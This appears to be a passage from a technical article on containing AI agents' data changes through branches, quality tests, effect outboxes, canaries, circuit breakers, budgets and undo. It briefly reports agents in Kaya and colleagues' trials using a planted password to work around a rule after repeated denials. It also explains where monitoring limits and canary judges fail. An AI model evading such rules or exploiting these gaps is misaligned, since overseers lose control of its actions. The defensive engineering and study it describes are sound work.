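Teams can get much of this protection without Bauplan. Data engineers have long used a pattern called write-audit-publish, in which a program writes new data where readers can't see it, tests it and then makes it visible. In *Data Engineering Patterns*, Moffatt traces the pattern's popularity to a 2017 conference talk about data quality at Netflix.

AWS has published an example that uses Iceberg branches to check readings from home temperature sensors. The ingestion program writes new readings to a staging branch, including one of 105°C from a living room. The audit checks that temperatures lie between −10 and 50°C, the range in the device's specification, and the check fails. The program then copies only the valid readings to an audit branch. It publishes them by fast-forwarding the main branch, which moves that branch's pointer to the latest snapshot on the audit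 branch.

The main drawback is that readers have to wait for the audit. AWS compares the pattern with a dead-letter queue, in which a program checks each row as it arrives, sends bad rows to a separate store and writes good rows directly to the live table. The queue makes good rows available sooner, but keeping the checks consistent is difficult when several programs write to the same table. The queue also wouldn't protect the shop's orders, because a check on arriving rows can't detect that old rows have disappeared.

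Iceberg's own branches are weaker than Bauplan's in two ways. Each branch belongs to a single table, so publishing three tables takes three fast-forwards, and a crash between them leaves the same half-updated pipeline. Branches also isolate changes to rows but not to columns. According to *Branching and Tagging* in Apache Iceberg's documentation, all of a table's branches share one schema, so an agent that drops a column on a branch also drops it for production readers. A catalog that keeps separate table metadata for each commit can avoid this.

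### How teams set the limits

Isolation only delays a bad change unless the tests detect it. Most data quality tests calculate a number and compare it with a threshold. The table applies some common tests to a branch where the agent has deleted 420,000 orders.

| Test | Example of a limit | Result for the bad delete |
|---|---|---|
| Schema contract | Expected columns and types; customer number never empty | Passes, because the columns haven't changed |
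| Row count | Table shrinks by at most 1% | Fails |
| Null rate | At most 0.1% of amounts missing | Passes, because whole rows have gone |
| Freshness | Newest order is less than an hour old | Probably passes |
| Learned range | Row count is normal compared with past runs | Depends on the history |

The simplest limits come from knowledge of the subject, like the temperature range in the sensor example. But fixed limits become outdated. AWS describes a retailer whose rule required daily sales of more than $1 million. Within a few months, daily sales had passed $2 million, so the rule would have accepted data that was missing half of a day's sales.

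A relative limit changes with the data. One AWS example requires the row count to be at least 90% of the lowest count in the last three runs and at most 120% of the highest. AWS also shows a version that uses the lowest count of the last 10 runs and the highest of the last 20. Because relative limits fall as a table shrinks, they can miss repeated small losses. Under the three-run rule, an agent that wrongly removes 9% of a table on every run passes each time, and after three runs about a quarter of the table is gone.

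Software can also learn the limits from previous runs. AWS's *DetectAnomalies* rule saves a statistic, such as a row count or the share of values present, on each run. Once it has enough history, it fails any run whose value looks anomalous. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) treats the choice of tests as an optimisation problem. It generates a combination of tests for a column from the column's data in previous runs and a target false-positive rate (the share of good runs that the tests may wrongly reject).

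The target false-positive rate has to be very low because large companies run thousands of pipelines. If a company tests 50 columns in each of 2,000 daily pipelines, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per column produces 100 false alarms a day. Engineers who receive that many will probably widen the limits or stop investigating, and either response makes a real error more likely to get through.

### The orders table under a 1% limit

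Suppose that the shop keeps its orders in a lakehouse and refuses to publish any change that shrinks the table by more than 1%. On the branch, the bad DELETE produces this result:

(10,000,000 − 9,580,000) ÷ 10,000,000 = 4.2%

The test fails, so the branch doesn't merge. The revenue pipeline and the billing job read only main, so they never use the damaged table and the 5,000 incorrect emails don't go out. The correct delete of 20,000 duplicates shrinks the table by 0.2% and passes. AWS's three-run rule would have allowed the bad delete if the table had recently held about 10 million rows, because the rule permits any count above 9 million.

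A smaller mistake also gets past the 1% limit. If the agent treats orders as duplicates whenever the same customer placed them within the same hour, it might delete the 20,000 duplicates and 60,000 genuine orders. The table shrinks by only 0.8%, so the platform publishes the result. A limit of 0.25% would stop this delete and still allow the correct one. Like the row cap in a policy, though, it requires a good estimate of the number of duplicates. No limit on the row count can detect an agent that deletes 20,000 genuine orders and leaves all the duplicates in place.

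Comparing the data with an independent record is more informative. AWS's *DQDL rule type reference* includes a test that compares totals, such as sales, between two datasets. Suppose the payment provider charged each customer once per genuine order and the average order is worth $50. After a correct clean-up, orders and payments both total $499 million. After the delete that also removes 60,000 genuine orders, the orders total $3 million less. A test with a 0.1% tolerance would catch this 0.6% gap, but it would still miss the loss of 9,000 average orders. A test that looks for an order matching every payment could catch the loss of a single order.

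These tests are easier to run on a branch than inside a transaction on the live table, because they can take an hour without making customers wait, but someone still has to devise them.

### A failed run that reaches production

Even good tests protect production only if every route to main goes through them. Sheng and colleagues examined this with Alloy, a tool that searches a small model of a system for a sequence of permitted steps that breaks a stated property. Their model contained tables, commits, branches and pipeline runs, and it assumed that Iceberg's guarantees for single tables hold. Alloy found a way to publish a half-updated pipeline. Applied to the shop, with F1 as a new forecast table, it works as follows:

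| Step | Main | Working branch |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's run opens branch A | O1, R1, S1 | A: O1, R1, S1 |
| The run writes new orders and fails | O1, R1, S1 | A: O2, R1, S1 |
| An agent creates branch B from A | O1, R1, S1 | B: O2, R1, S1 |
| The agent adds a forecast table | O1, R1, S1 | B: O2, R1, S1, F1 |
| The agent merges B into main | O2, R1, S1, F1 | |

A merge applies every change on the branch that main lacks, so the abandoned O2 goes into production along with the forecast. The agent may not know that the engineer's run failed, and its tests can all pass if they cover only the forecast table.

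The platform could hide the branches of failed runs, just as PostgreSQL hides the changes of a cancelled transaction. But a failed branch can contain hours of good work, which agents could then no longer reuse. If only the revenue step was faulty, an agent with access to the branch could correct that step and reuse the finished orders table. Sheng and colleagues want to keep that option, and in July 2026 the GitLake paper still listed the problem as unsolved. A narrower fix would let agents build on a failed branch but block the merge until the failed run's remaining tables have been rebuilt and tested.

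The counterexample weakens the claim that bad states are impossible to publish, and Sheng and colleagues call the design "(almost)" correct. It also shows the benefit of a design simple enough to model, which let them find the fault by searching for it.

### Holding back messages and payments

A data branch can't isolate effects outside the data system, such as sending an email. Bauplan avoids this problem by running pipeline functions without internet access, but many agents have to send messages or call outside services. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a system built mainly at Tsinghua University, extends checked publication to these external effects.

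Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Emails, messages and calls to outside services go into a holding area called the effect outbox. Cordon also records lineage, meaning which results the agent used to produce each later result, change or message. At the end of the task, it may commit only if three conditions hold:

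commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and Cₜ is the constraints at that time: the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. E is the set of external effects, and W and D are the writes and deletes. To pass validation, the task as a whole must satisfy the constraints, the external effects must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to undo the writes and deletes. If the task fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the messages.

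Lineage helps prevent harm from a sequence of calls that are each permitted. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a message to the on-call team. The lineage record connects the message to the key, so Cordon can hold the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine categories of existing defence with five types of risk, including writes to sensitive files, leaked secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Adapters that imitated the existing defences stopped 14 of the actions before they took effect, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45.

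The same team built Cordon, the workflows and the imitations of its rivals, and it used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The workflows target harm that becomes visible only across several steps, which is what Cordon records. Each adapter faced only the five workflows in its own category, so the total of 14 doesn't measure how well several defences would work together. The perfect score shows that Cordon's mechanism works on the problems it was designed for, but not how much harm it would prevent elsewhere.

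Cordon's overhead looks moderate. On subsets of two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. On the risky workflows, tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds with Cordon when a person approved every flagged commit, compared with 25.6 seconds without it.

Cordon's guarantees don't cover tools whose effects it can't observe, such as opaque plugins. The prototype's shadow copy consists of files, so an agent that changes a live database would also need a database branch or transaction. The outbox can't hold an action whose result the agent needs before it can continue, such as a payment that returns a confirmation number. In the orders example, it also wouldn't hold the 5,000 emails, because the billing job sends them on its own schedule and not through the agent's tools. Keeping the bad delete from reaching the table that the job reads would prevent those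 emails.

### Branches for operational databases

Most of the work described so far concerns lakehouses and files. The shop's real orders table, which the checkout writes to all day, is more likely to be in an operational database such as PostgreSQL. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that databases of every kind need to be redesigned for agents, which they expect to become the main users of data systems. They point out that agents try many things and discard most of them. On Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

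In the proposed design, an agent sends a "probe", which combines queries with a plain-language note about their purpose and the accuracy needed. The database can then give an approximate answer, reuse work from similar queries or offer a hint about where to look. In a small trial, hints written by experts reduced the number of SQL queries per task by 18%.

For changes to data, Liu and colleagues propose "multi-world isolation", in which thousands of nearly identical branches share storage but can't affect each other. An agent looking for a replacement crew for a delayed flight could try many sets of updates and show a human planner the best ones. The proposal is a research agenda and leaves open how to reconcile branches with production and with each other.

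Several products already offer database branches. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared them on five simulated types of agent work, from software development to simulations with 1,000 parallel workers.

| Product | How a branch shares data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neon | Shares the log of past changes and rebuilds pages from it when needed | 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches; no built-in merge |
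| Dolt | Shares parts of a tree of data, much as Git does with code | Reads become 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulate |
| Xata, Tiger Data | Share storage blocks underneath the database | Much slower than the others at creating branches |
| PostgreSQL 18 file clone | Shares disk blocks through the file system | Disconnects every user of the original during cloning |

In July 2026, Ang and colleagues concluded that current branchable databases don't support agentic workloads, partly because many took seconds or minutes to create a branch. No product completed all five of their workloads within two hours. These results matter less for safety, because an agent that deletes duplicate orders needs only one branch and can wait a minute for it. Dolt also handled three of the five workloads, including data cleaning.

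An ordinary transaction that stays open for the whole task is a poor substitute for an isolated copy. It holds locks and forces the database to keep old row versions that it would otherwise remove. It also ends when the connection does, so a colleague can't inspect the result the next morning.

Faster branches would make review a problem, because a person or program has to check their contents. Sheng and colleagues expect agents' exploration to grow faster than people's capacity to review it. They have experimented with letting users query several branches at once, so an analyst can get a provisional answer without anyone approving a merge.

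### When the original keeps changing

A branch shows the agent the data as it was when the branch was created, while the live table keeps changing. Suppose the agent creates its branch at 10:00 and is ready to publish at 11:00, and customers have placed 2,000 orders in between. Replacing the live table with the branch's version would erase those orders. Iceberg's fast-forward doesn't allow this, because main has snapshots that the branch lacks, so the team has to combine the two versions another way.

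Bauplan's users rarely face this problem. In the company's records, about 10 in every 100,000 attempted merges conflicted. Sheng and colleagues explain that code generates the tables, so a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the same code at the same time. That rate is little help in predicting conflicts on a live orders table. GitLake merges snapshots of whole tables, so the checkout's new orders would probably conflict with the agent's delete every time. Sheng and colleagues accept that their method suits large batch jobs better than very frequent, small updates, and say they chose this deliberately.

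A database that merges individual rows, as Dolt does, can keep the 2,000 new orders and apply the agent's deletes. But a merge can be wrong even when it reports no conflict. For example, the checkout fault might have stored one order twice, as rows A and B. At 10:30, a support worker notices the duplicate and deletes row A from the live table. On the branch, where row A still exists, the agent deletes row B. The two changes affect different rows, so the merge succeeds and the order disappears. The agent's tests passed because they ran on data that was half an hour out of date.

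Neon's users face a similar risk. Without a merge command, they would have to rerun the tested DELETE on the live table, where it might match new orders that nobody has checked.

The usual remedy is to test the combined result just before publishing it, and to start again if the live data has changed during the test. On a busy table, the test could keep restarting indefinitely unless the team briefly pauses writes. For a small change, the agent can instead use the branch to work out which 20,000 rows to delete. A short transaction on the live table then deletes each row only if its duplicate still exists.

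This works because the team knows in advance what the delete depends on. For more open-ended tasks, the team often doesn't know. Sun, Wang and Li (2026) note in *Agentic Transaction* that agents discover the data and tools they need as they go, so a system often can't identify conflicts between tasks before they start. An agent might read a price list and use it an hour later to correct invoices. If someone has updated the prices in the meantime, the corrections will be wrong even if nobody else has changed the invoices. To catch this, the system would have to record everything the agent read and check before publication that none of it has changed.

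## Gradual release and automatic stops

Tests on a branch can show what a change does to stored data, but not how the customers, services and scheduled jobs that use the data will react. A canary rollout measures that reaction. The team applies the change to a small share of live data or traffic, compares that share with the rest, and continues only if nothing important has got worse.

Canaries are standard practice in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on the subject, reports that new program versions and configuration changes trigger most of the company's incidents. Test environments differ from production and tests rarely cover every situation, so some faults will get through. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian,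 2022) adds that an exact replica of production may be impossible to maintain. On this view, a team should limit how many users encounter the faults that reach production, and for how long.

This reasoning fits agents well because a rule blocks only the mistakes its author foresaw, and a test on a branch detects only what its author thought to measure. If customers in one region can't find their orders, the team can stop the rollout without having foreseen the cause. Gradual release also limits the effects that a rollback can't undo. If the bad DELETE had reached only 2% of the shop's orders, the billing job would have sent about 100 incorrect statements instead of 5,000.

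### A canary step by step

Google's example is a web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. Released everywhere at once, it would break a fifth of all requests until engineers noticed. If only 5% of traffic goes to the new version, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the slice. It has to be large and varied enough to represent the rest, and the trial has to last long enough. A fault that appears only under heavy load won't show up at night.
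2. Keep a control, meaning an unchanged part of the system that the team measures over the same period. Comparing the system with its own past is riskier, because Monday's traffic differs from Sunday's.
3. Compare a few metrics that reflect what users experience, such as failed requests and response times. The team has to record them separately for the canary and the control, because an overall failure rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise.
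4. Promote or revert. Google suggests promoting in stages, with a small first stage that looks for obvious trouble such as crashes, and larger stages for subtler metrics.

A gradual software release is easy to revert because the old version is still running, and the team only has to send traffic back to it. But if an agent deletes rows from a live table, the team can restore them only from a copy saved beforehand.

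### Slices of data

A slice of data can be a partition (a part of a table that the database stores separately, such as one month's orders), a tenant (one client organisation in a system that serves many) or a region. In the duplicate-orders example, the engineer could let the agent first clean a region that holds 2% of the rows. The figures below assume that orders and duplicates are spread evenly.

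| | Whole table | Region with 2% of rows |
|---|---|---|
| Orders before the delete | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Duplicates to remove | 20,000 | 400 |
| Orders the bad DELETE removes | 420,000 | 8,400 |
| Genuine orders lost | 400,000 | 8,000 |

The region should lose 400 rows but loses 8,400. A program that compares the two numbers can stop the agent before it starts the next region, which saves 392,000 genuine orders.

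This check depends on someone expecting about 400 deletions. Comparing the canary region with the others can't supply that number, because even a correct delete would shrink the canary region and leave the others unchanged. The comparison is more useful for metrics that a correct delete shouldn't affect, such as the share of order lookups that return "not found". The choice of canary region also matters, because if customers there rarely buy the same thing twice in a day, the faulty statement may do little damage in the trial and a lot everywhere else.

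Shared tables make slicing harder. Google warns that a canary and its control often use the same data store, so a bad canary can also harm the control, and the comparison may show no difference. Suppose deleting an order at the shop returns its items to a stock table that all regions share. The 8,000 wrongly deleted orders would inflate the stock figures everywhere, and every region would start selling goods that have already left the warehouse. An absolute limit on overselling would catch this, but a comparison between regions might not. Some changes can't be sliced by row at all, such as dropping a column, which affects every region at once.

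When services mostly read a data set, such as a product catalogue, a team can release a change to a few servers first instead of to a few rows. Those servers load the new version while the rest keep the old one. This works poorly for an orders table, because customers would keep adding orders to both versions and the two would diverge. QCon SF's *Crisis to Calm*, a 2018 talk about data validation at Netflix, argues that a data update can affect a service as much as a code release, and describes "data canaries" as part of the company's response.

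### How many observations a canary needs

Suppose that 1% of order lookups normally fail, and the shop wants to notice if a change raises this to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the power). The number of lookups needed in each group is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

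Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, respectively. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference between their failure rates.

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The canary and the control therefore need about 2,300 lookups each. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects take many more lookups to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 163,000 lookups per group.

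Larger mistakes take fewer lookups to detect. The bad DELETE removes 4% of the region's genuine orders, so if customers look up orders at random, the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. Detecting that takes about 280 lookups per group. The delete that removed 60,000 genuine orders and passed the 1% row-count limit would raise the rate to about 1.6%, which would take 5,600 lookups per group to detect.

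Collecting the observations takes time. The shop receives about 10,000 orders a day, so a region with 2% of them gets 200. If the metric is the share of new orders whose payment fails, a canary there needs nearly 12 days to collect 2,300 observations. A region with 20% of the orders would need little more than a day, but would expose ten times as many customers to the change. An agent can finish the whole clean-up in minutes, so a team that wants a proper comparison has to make it wait until the observations are in.

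### Looking at the results early

The calculation assumes that the team tests the data once, after all 2,300 observations have arrived. But people want to stop a harmful change sooner. Lindon and colleagues at Netflix found that developers there repeatedly ran tests designed for a single use during a canary. Each extra test is another chance for random noise to trigger a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

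A simple remedy is to divide the 5% evenly among the ten looks, testing each at the 0.5% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but the team has to fix the number of looks in advance, and real faults become harder to detect.

Sequential tests let a team check the results after every observation. Lindon and colleagues draw a band around the measured distribution of a metric in each group. The bands narrow as data arrives. The method sets their width so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, they contain the true distributions throughout the test. Once the two bands no longer overlap at any one value of the metric, a program can stop the canary immediately. However, at any given sample size, these bands are wider than those designed for a single look.

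Comparing whole distributions also detects faults that leave the average unchanged. Netflix measures how long a title takes to start after a viewer presses play. A new version might make most starts slightly faster and a few extremely slow without changing the average. Another rule ends the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter, since the test of a harmless change could otherwise run forever. Lindon and colleagues demonstrated the method on two cases at Netflix. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a similar test for counts of events, such as errors logged by each version.

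These methods control how often a harmless change causes an alarm. If harmful changes are rare, most alarms may still be false.

### Automated judges at Netflix and Google

Kayenta is an open-source program from Google and Netflix that determines whether a canary passes. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that a team typically sends about 1% of traffic to the new version and an equal share to a freshly started copy of the old one, which is the control. The control is a fresh copy because servers that have been running for weeks behave differently from ones that have just started.

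Kayenta then compares each metric using the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values from both groups and doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve. Kayenta is part of the release platform Spinnaker, whose documentation page *How canary judgment works* says when the default judge flags a metric. The test must show a difference with 98% confidence, and the difference must exceed both a tolerance and the limit that the engineer set. The score for a group of metrics is the percentage that pass, and the final score is a weighted average of the group scores.

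Suppose the shop gives equal weight to a group of four service metrics, all of which pass, and a group of five data metrics, four of which pass. The groups score 100 and 80, so the canary scores 90. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with 95 as the pass mark and 75 as the minimum for a marginal result. A score of 90 is therefore marginal, and the team can have a person decide whether to continue the release. If the engineer had marked the failing metric as critical and it had crossed its critical limit, the score would be zero and the release would roll back.

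A pass means only that Kayenta found no clear evidence of harm. In one example in the documentation, response times rise by 23%, above the permitted 20%, but the canary passes because the data is noisy. By default, Kayenta also excludes metrics with no data from the score, although the canary fails if at least half of the metrics have no data.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a different judge that Google uses internally, a central service that checked hundreds of thousands of production changes a day, including new data sets. A release tool sets up the canary and requests a pass or fail verdict from the service, usually based on at least five minutes of data. One check compares the sizes of the data sets that the canary and control servers have loaded into memory, which would reveal a large accidental deletion.

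Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They also report noticeably more outage reviews among teams that didn't use it, though those teams may have differed in other ways. The service's developers considered ignoring some failed canaries at random to measure the benefit, but expected the results to be too noisy. They mostly studied past outages that the service could have caught but didn't. Other published figures are weaker. According to Google Cloud, the navigation app Waze, which Google owns, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that over 80% of service releases at CloudKitchens go through a canary. They expect the practice to matter more as AI writes more code.

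All of this evidence is about software companies releasing their own changes. It supports the claim that canaries catch faults that tests miss, but it doesn't measure how well canaries would work on an agent's deletes.

Google's service learns what is normal from earlier releases, so if someone keeps retrying a release that fails, the service eventually classifies the dangerous behaviour as normal. Davidovič and Beyer expected people to retry less as they came to trust the verdicts. Repeated retries would be a bigger problem with agents. An agent in a loop could retry dozens of times in an hour, so the release tool would need to limit retries.

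### Circuit breakers

A canary is used to decide on one change, while a circuit breaker runs continuously and stops further actions after repeated failures or when a threshold is crossed. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) credits the software version to Nygard (2007). The names of its states come from electrical circuits, where a closed switch lets current flow, so a closed breaker allows actions.

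| State | What happens to calls | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go through | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker refuses them | A waiting period ends |
| Half-open | One trial call goes through | Success closes the breaker; failure opens it again |

The waiting period keeps a service that fails intermittently from switching on and off repeatedly. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing* also restores traffic gradually after a successful trial call, so a newly recovered tool doesn't get every waiting request at once.

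*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) is a program with a circuit breaker that sits between coding agents and the service that runs their language model. By default, the breaker opens if at least half of 20 requests fail, refuses all requests for 10 seconds and then lets one through. In simulations with 10 or more agents sharing a connection, 72% to 100% of the agents failed without HiveMind and 0% to 18% failed with it. The team also switched off parts of the system one at a time and found that automatic retries mattered most, so these results are weak evidence for the breaker itself. The main tests used a simulated model service. HiveMind is also designed to protect the model service, not the data that the agents change.

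A breaker that protects data needs a different way to recover. An overloaded service may recover if agents leave it alone for 10 seconds, but an agent that has misread its task will probably still misread it after the wait. After an agent has repeatedly failed in the same way, *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) allows another attempt only if there is new trusted evidence or an independent check that retrying is safe. The system keeps the steps that succeeded and doesn't repeat them, and a successful recovery doesn't give the agent a new budget. For the orders table, the trial call could be a delete on a branch, or the breaker could stay open until the engineer resets it.

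### What should stop an agent

An exhausted budget is the simplest trigger for an automatic stop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and online services, describes budgets as a way both to save money and to set a fixed point at which the agent has to stop, hand over to a person or roll back. The survey's other reasons to stop include missing evidence, a failed check and observations that keep contradicting each other.

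Where a program counts an agent's usage can determine whether its limit takes effect. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, tested an agent framework that limits the number of steps. With one model, none of the 10 runs finished. The model sometimes wrote tool calls in an invalid format, and the framework ran out of retries before its step counter could take effect. *Token Budgets* avoids this problem by deducting from the budget at every call to the model, whether or not the reply is usable.

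Repeated denials are another warning sign. A single denial can help the agent correct its statement, but after several, the agent may be looking for a way around the rule, as some agents in Kaya and colleagues' trials did by using a planted password. A breaker that opened at the third denial would give the agent less time to find a workaround, though it might find one after the first.

Failed repairs can also do more harm than the original fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives an agent separate allowances for retrying, changing its plan, switching tools and switching models, along with limits on time and cost. Failed repairs still count against their allowance, and when it runs out, the system stops or asks for help.

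Finally, an agent may stay within every limit and still make no progress. *Bounded Loops* (2026) alternates between a worker, which attempts the task, and an independent gate, which checks the result. The loop ends after a maximum number of attempts, or after a set number without progress. For example, suppose the loop ends after three attempts without progress. An agent reconciling orders with payments reduces the mismatches from 500 to 480, and the loop ends when the next three attempts bring no improvement. *Bounded Loops* also records whether a loop ended because the work passed, the budget ran out, an approval was missing, someone used the kill switch or the gate couldn't check the result. A pipeline should publish only if the work passed, because the other reasons don't indicate that the result is good.

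An agent stopped halfway through a task can leave the data half-changed. HiveMind warns an agent when it has used 85% of its token budget, and saves the agent's state before stopping it at 100%. On a database, the breaker should either let the current transaction finish or cancel it, and record which batches the agent has completed.

### One agent, one pipeline or the whole fleet

Breakers can cover different amounts of activity. The limits in this table are examples for the shop.

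| Breaker on | What opens it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Three denials in one task | That agent's tool calls |
| A pipeline | The orders table has shrunk by more than 1% since the last run | The revenue rebuild and the billing job |
| The fleet | All agents together try to delete more than 50,000 orders in an hour | Every agent's writes |

A circuit breaker on a single agent disrupts the least work. But it counts failures, so it can't detect a mistake made in one valid statement, such as a bad DELETE that succeeds on the first attempt.

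A pipeline breaker can still limit the damage, because the drop in the row count would open it before the billing job sends any emails. The slides for QCon SF's *Crisis to Calm* list similar breakers at Netflix that check a data set's integrity, look for duplicates and count objects. Engineers can turn each one on or off, change its threshold and exclude particular cases. Unlike a test that blocks one publication, a breaker like this stays open, and later runs have to wait until a test or a person resets it.

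Only a fleet-wide breaker can detect harm that is spread across many agents. Suppose 40 agents each clean a different part of the orders table, and each may delete up to 10,000 rows. If they all use the same faulty definition of a duplicate and delete 9,000 genuine orders each, the shop loses 360,000 orders and no agent exceeds its limit. With a shared limit of 50,000 rows, the gateway would allow five of these deletes and refuse the sixth. This case is realistic because agents often share a model and a prompt, and so make the same mistakes. A false alarm from a fleet-wide breaker also does the most harm, because it stops all the agents' useful work and can itself cause an outage.

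*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) lists "budget and breaker" as one of seven functions in a proposed system for governing agents, separate from setting and enforcing permissions.

### An agent that judges the canary

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes using an agent to help decide whether to promote a change in CI/CD, the automated building, testing and release of software. The agent reads the canary's metrics and recommends promoting, pausing or rolling back, with a confidence score. A policy engine with fixed rules then blocks promotion if the canary's error rate exceeds the baseline by more than 2%, and asks a person to decide if the agent's confidence is below 0.8.

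If the 2% means percentage points, the rule is loose for a service that normally fails 1% of requests, because it would allow the rate to reach 3%. A fixed limit also doesn't account for sample size. After 50 requests, two failures are enough to cross it, and that happens by chance about 9% of the time when the true rate is still 1%.

The design also lets the agent earn autonomy in four tiers, from giving advice to acting alone with a kill switch. At the third tier, it can roll back a canary that receives up to 20% of traffic. To reach the top tier, it needs a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments. That record doesn't rule out occasional violations, because an agent that breaks policy in 3% of deployments would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 without a violation.

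Baqar and colleagues present a case study in which the share of failed changes fell, but they describe the results as "anonymized/simulated". The results table gives a drop from 8.5% to 5.9%, while the text gives 9.8% to 6.1%. The proposal usefully describes how the parts could fit together, but these numbers shouldn't count as evidence that it works.

### Updates to the agent itself

An agent's behaviour can change without a new model, because its prompt, memory and tools also shape what it does, and some agents now edit these themselves. An agent that has cleaned tables safely for months may no longer do so safely after such an update. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, November 2026) proposed treating each update as a release.

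The agent may propose an update but can't approve it. The system freezes the proposed version and compares it with the current one on tasks the agent hasn't seen. The update must improve at least one main objective by a set margin. No protected ability may fall more than a set amount below its level in a fixed reference version. Using a fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up over successive updates, as they can when each version is compared only with the last. If the update passes and meets hard requirements such as permission limits, it runs as a canary with restricted traffic, tools or spending. It becomes permanent if the canary meets criteria set in advance.

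The scores may come from an evaluator that is too generous to the new version, so Lonkar corrects for this:

lower bound = measured gain − sampling margin − upper estimate of the evaluator's optimism

The update counts as an improvement only if this lower bound reaches the required margin. An agent could keep proposing updates until one passed by luck, so the jth test gets a share of the permitted error proportional to 1/j². Because these shares have a finite sum, the total chance of wrongly accepting an update stays below 5% however many the agent proposes, provided the method's assumptions hold.

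The guarantee requires a lot of data. Under Lonkar's conservative formula, reliably accepting an update that beats its margin by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about 85,000 observations per metric for the first update and 232,000 for the hundredth. Few teams could collect that many for an agent that repairs pipelines a few times a day.

Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, without a real agent or a canary. When the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, a rule without the correction accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series, while the corrected rule accepted none. With only 5,000 observations per sample, the corrected rule also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good updates. When Lonkar used unrepresentative data to estimate how much the evaluator overrated updates, the corrected rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 series.

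Lonkar considers a canary on a small share of traffic sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent that changes records may need a shadow mode, in which it proposes actions that don't run, or a person's approval for each action, because restoring the old prompt doesn't restore the rows that the new version deleted.

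## Acting live with automatic undo

If a system records every change an agent makes and can quickly restore the previous state, there is less need to predict what each action will do. The agent can work on live data, and a program can reverse any change that turns out badly.

The main argument for working this way is that nobody can foresee every side effect. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that checks before an action are of limited use in cloud systems, where conditions keep changing and some side effects appear only after a command has run. For example, a rule that checks the shop's DELETE statement could miss effects on the revenue table or the billing job, because neither appears in the statement.

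Acting live also suits systems that are already broken. If an online store's checkout is down, a repair on an isolated copy doesn't help customers until someone publishes it, and waiting for a person's approval prolongs the outage. Undo also makes trial and error safer, because an agent can reverse a failed repair before trying another.

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may notice a language model's mistake only after doing a lot of other work. It proposes a command line that changes the real files immediately and saves the old version of anything it modifies. Other programs can use the new files for weeks, and the user can still restore the old ones. If the changes were made in an isolated copy, other programs could use them only after a merge, when the user could no longer simply discard them. The paper reports no measurements, and its design covers only files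 on one machine.

All of this assumes that the system really can reverse what the agent does, which depends on the action.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how far they can be undone. It calls the first class "idempotent", though that word more often describes an action that has the same effect however many times it runs.

| Class | What undo can achieve | Example at the shop |
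|---|---|---|
| Read-only | There is nothing to undo | Count the orders |
| Reversible | An inverse action restores the earlier state exactly | Hide a product, then show it again |
| Compensable | A later action makes the outcome acceptable | Send a wrong statement, then a correction |
| Irreversible | Nothing works, or the cost is prohibitive | Delete the only copy of the orders |

An action's class depends on the system around it. Deleting orders, for example, is reversible only if a snapshot exists. An engineer can therefore move an action into a safer class by changing the system. Zhai and colleagues argue that this is the only way to make actions easier to reverse, since even a more capable model can't unsend an email. A developer could add a cancel function to a tool or move the irreversible steps to the end of a task.

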